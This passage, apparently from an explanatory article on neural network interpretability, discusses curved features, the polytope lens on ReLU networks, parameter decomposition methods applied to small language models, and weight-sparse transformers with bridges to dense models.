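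Curved features can meet the reconstruction requirement with fewer numbers than latents need, and the weekday experiments show that at least one of them has a causal role. Engels and colleagues also define indivisibility more precisely than researchers have done for most latents. Curved features are still far from a complete account of a model, since the known examples are mostly concepts that people expected to form a line or a loop. Shapes in two or three dimensions are easy to plot and understand, but Engels and colleagues consider it possible that most features have more dimensions, which would make them harder to understand.

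### Where a direction stops working

A network with ReLU neurons divides its inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. The two-neuron network that answers yes when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1 has three of them:

| Value of a + b | Active neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | n₁ | a + b |
| Above 1 | n₁ and n₂ | 2 − (a + b) |

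If both inputs rise equally from zero, the output climbs to 1 when each input reaches 0.5, then falls back to 0 when each reaches 1. Moving in the same direction has the opposite effect after the inputs cross the boundary, so "more of this direction" has a fixed meaning only inside one region.

This is the case for treating regions as units, which Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) made in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as the strip between a + b = 0 and a + b = 1. They made three predictions:

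- A direction that seems polysemantic passes through several regions, each with a single meaning.
- Boundaries between polytopes tend to fall where the meaning of the input changes.
- The polytopes show how far one can follow a feature's direction before it leaves the range in which the network normally uses it.

If the last prediction is right, it would help explain why pushing a latent twice as hard sometimes gives a different result instead of a stronger one.

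Regions meet several of the six requirements by construction. Inside a polytope, the linear formula reproduces a ReLU network's output exactly. Every input belongs to some polytope, so the description is complete. The weights determine the boundaries, so two analysts with the same network must find the same boundaries. Polytopes also have a kind of causal role, because the polytope an input falls into determines which formula the network applies to it.

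There are too many regions for a list of them to be useful. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proved that all inputs with the same pattern of neuron states form one convex polytope, and that N neurons with k linear pieces each allow up to kᴺ patterns. A ReLU has two pieces, so one block the size of GPT-2 XL's, with 6,400 neurons, allows up to 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 1,927 digits. Most of these patterns can't occur, because 6,400 flat boundaries can divide a 1,600-dimensional space into only a limited number of pieces, but that limit still has more than 1,500 digits. Two neighbouring polytopes usually differ in the state of one neuron, and their formulas are nearly the same.

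An analyst therefore has to merge polytopes into larger regions. Black and colleagues compared polytopes to atoms and these regions to molecules. Merging loses the exact formula and requires a rule for which polytopes belong together, so the resulting units are no longer unique. A transformer such as GPT-2 also has no exact polytopes, because its smooth activation function has no sharp boundaries and attention multiplies activations by one another.

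The calm zones around the seven weekdays are regions in this looser sense. Gupta and colleagues found them by measuring sensitivity instead of listing polytopes, but they already knew that there were seven days and where to look. Finding the regions for a concept nobody has thought of is much harder.

### Splitting up the weights

Activations reflect the text that produced them as well as the network. If "blue" and "square" always occur together in an analyst's collection, studying activations from that collection can't show whether the network handles them separately. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that statistical regularities in data can produce the same kind of circular geometry, so even the weekday ring's shape may come from how people write about weekdays. An SAE can find latents with accurate labels even in a network with random weights. A trained network's weights, by contrast,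 are the same on every input, and they perform the calculation.

The weights don't come with a division into parts either. Take the matrix that leaves any pair of numbers (x, y) unchanged. We can split it into one part that copies x and another that copies y. We can also split it into a part that writes the average of x and y in both places and a part that adds back what is missing:

(x, y) = ((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2) + ((x − y)/2, (y − x)/2)

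Both splits add up to the same matrix. But if the network only receives pairs such as (3, 3) and (2, −2), each input uses just one part of the second split and both parts of the first. Parameter decomposition looks for splits like the second, so it still depends on data to decide which parts the network uses.

Braun and others introduced the approach in 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition, which estimates how much each part contributes to an output. Its successors have kept the same aims, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*:

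- The components add up to the network's actual weights.
- As few components as possible are necessary on any one input.
- Removing the others, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The third aim rules out lookup tables like the one that would score perfectly as a set of Hu and colleagues' atoms. Here the table would have one component for each training text, which reproduces the model's answer to that text by itself, plus a final component that makes the total correct. Switching some of the supposedly unnecessary components back on would make the answers wrong, which would reveal the lookup table.

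In the attribution-based version, each component was a full set of weights, as large as the network itself, so a thousand components took as much memory as a thousand copies of the model. It was also sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these components with much smaller pieces of single matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

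Each piece measures the input along the direction v and writes the result along the direction u, and Δ is what the pieces leave out. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is on the current input, from g = 0 (unnecessary) to g = 1 (necessary). Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A necessary piece therefore stays at full strength, while an unnecessary one can be scaled to anything between 0 and 1, which shouldn't change the output.

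Researchers have tested these methods on toy networks with known mechanisms. The methods recovered mechanisms that were spread over several neurons or layers, worked on features in superposition, or had more than one dimension. The stochastic version identified the mechanisms better than its predecessor. It also avoided making the learned weights too small, a fault similar to the shrinkage in SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

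### From toy networks to language models

Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Removing pieces at random was too weak a test, so during training they also searched for the combination of removals that did the most damage. They found 9,972 pieces in use across the model's 24 internal matrices. Processing a token required 205 of them on average, or about 2 percent.

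The method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, by a slightly different count, as its capacity varied from half to four times the original, while the dictionaries of transcoders kept growing. The number of Hu and colleagues' atoms had not levelled off either. A stable number is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that each run finds the same pieces.

The pieces were also useful for attention, where researchers have struggled to find units. Many transformers have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In this model, one query piece and one key piece produced most of the attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention, while removing most other query pieces had little effect on average. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of the mechanism.

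Reconstruction is weaker. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that the method considered necessary, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about where it had been after 12 percent of its training. The evidence for the causal claims is also incomplete. A 20-step search for harmful removals lowered the probability of a typical next token by a factor of about 2.3, but a 320-step search lowered it by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁷, so removing some combinations of "unnecessary" pieces still ruins the model's predictions. The group doesn't want complete robustness, because a thorough search can exploit faint noise in parts that play no real role, but it can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

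To test their understanding, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects, though they say they picked a favourable case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects.

Some pieces did two unrelated things, depending on whether the input pointed along v or against it. Neurons with two poles raise the same problem, and the group added a penalty to discourage it. The group has no general measure of how simple a piece is, so whether the pieces are indivisible is unsettled here too. Once the group left out inputs on which a piece barely mattered, language models could spot the odd one out among the piece's examples about as well as they could for transcoder latents.

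By September 2026, researchers had applied parameter decomposition to larger models, one matrix at a time. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split a single matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. They trained an SAE together with the weight pieces, with each latent switching one piece on or off. Training compared the pieces' combined output with the matrix's own output, so the training signal didn't pass through all the later layers. On Gemma 2 2B, a judge picked out the example that didn't belong 62 percent of the time with their method and 20 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing, with Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and the older one had not yet been shown to work on this kind of model.

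To reach this scale, Cao and colleagues gave up some of the properties that distinguished weight components. They left out the rule that unnecessary pieces must be removable in any combination, which had protected against lookup tables, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their method also returns to using activations to determine which pieces count as active. They describe a transcoder as a special case of their method, so the distinction between activation units and weight units is now one of degree.

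### Training a cleaner network

All these methods look for the parts of a finished network. Developers could instead train networks whose parts are easier to separate. Bricken and colleagues had tried this by keeping most neurons inactive, but the neurons were still polysemantic. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao and colleagues instead restricted the connections by forcing most of the weights to zero. In a dense network with GPT-2 XL's dimensions, each MLP neuron takes 1,600 numbers as input. If training left only one weight in a hundred nonzero, each neuron would take about 16, few enough for a person to examine.

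For a set of simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of each network as they could without losing the behaviour. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only these circuits, a tiny fraction of the network, severely damaged performance on the tasks. Showing that a small circuit is both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour gives better causal evidence than most of the methods above.

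Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found many single weights interpretable in these models. The units are the network's own neurons and weights, so the list is complete, reconstruction is exact, and no second network can introduce errors. The units are unique only for the network at hand, since a second training run might not produce the same circuits.

Forcing most weights to zero greatly reduces how much a network of a given size can learn, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe these models as retaining only some ability to model language. The 16-fold figure doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares models with similar prediction errors, not similar size or training cost. A company that wants the strongest possible model has little reason to train one this way, and people most want to understand the strong models.

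Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Linear maps, which they call bridges, translate activations between the two at each stage, and training requires that any mixture of sparse and dense layers still predict text well. An analyst could then study a mechanism in the sparse model and apply the result to the dense one. Good predictions from the mixtures show that the two models exchange usable information, but the models could still compute it differently between bridges. To test this, an experimenter would have to change a unit in the sparse model, translate the change, and check whether the dense model responds as the sparse circuit predicts.
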